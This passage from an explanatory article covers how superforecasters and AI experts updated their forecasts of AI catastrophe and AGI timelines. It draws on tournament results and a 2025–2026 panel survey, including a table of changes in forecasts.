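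Arithmetic also limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. A person's forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% would therefore contradict themselves by giving more than a 10% chance of later reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already contributes 0.1% to that average. The question that would have done most to bring the two sides together, the one about copying and shutdown, would on average have narrowed the gap of nearly 23 percentage points between a typical pair of opponents by only about one point.

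The question that mattered most to the sceptics was whether other superforecasters would change their view by 2030. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%, and if they did not, to 0.02%. The concerned participants looked to respected AI alignment researchers in the same way. If those researchers changed their view, the median concerned estimate would fall to 6%, and otherwise it would rise to about 32%.

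This is the best evidence that superforecasters relied on their peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think they probably did so for information rather than to conform, since trusted peers who changed their minds would presumably have done so because of some surprising discovery. Either motive could have much the same effect on a debate. If each superforecaster waits for the others to move, an expert with a good case must convince many of them at about the same time, and persuading one makes little difference.

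### Whether events did better than argument

If the sceptics trusted demonstrations more than theory, the years after 2022 should have moved them more than the tournament did. The first test was GPT-4, which appeared shortly before the adversarial collaboration began, yet the sceptics' median forecast for catastrophe hardly changed. Public events did lower the concerned group's estimates, because some members had not expected governments to take the risk so seriously.

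Later surveys found larger changes in views on AI's importance. In 2025 and 2026, the institute repeatedly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) compares the first round with the eighth, using only people who answered both. For one question, respondents rated how far AI would change society on a numbered scale with levels such as "technology of the century".

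| Mean forecast on the scale | First round | Eighth round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, and the gap between them fell by half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Nobody was paying them to persuade each other, so events are a natural explanation for the shift, though panel members could also have read or heard arguments elsewhere. The superforecasters began lower than the experts and had more room to rise, but the public began lower still and barely moved, so living through the same developments was evidently not enough to move forecasts much. Superforecasters may follow AI news more closely, or be more willing to revise a forecast when the news changes. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast.

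The panel's dates for AGI seem to reverse the 2022 result. In the tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was fourteen years later than the experts'. In a survey in April and May 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The new question used a demanding standard that required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

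But participants gave those dates on the assumption that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. The assumption excludes every future in which AGI comes after 2100 or never, which makes the dates earlier. For example, a superforecaster might give the same 80%, put half of it before 2047 and spread the other half evenly over the years to 2100. The chance of AGI would then be 40% by 2047 and would not reach 50% until about 2060, which was the superforecasters' median in 2022.

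The panel's members and its definition of AGI also differ from the tournament's, so we can't use the two sets of dates to measure how far the original participants have moved. Comparing which group expected AGI later is more informative, because both groups on the panel answered the same question under the same condition. The tournament's superforecasters expected AGI later than its experts did, but by 2026 this was no longer true of the superforecasters and experts on the panel. Superforecasters may have changed their minds because of recent results, or the panel's experts may have expected slower progress than the tournament's experts, many of whom came from circles where concern about AI was common.

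A superforecaster who had always discounted the specialists' enthusiasm could forecast a date as early as 2047 after seeing AI pass one test after another, without coming to trust the specialists more.
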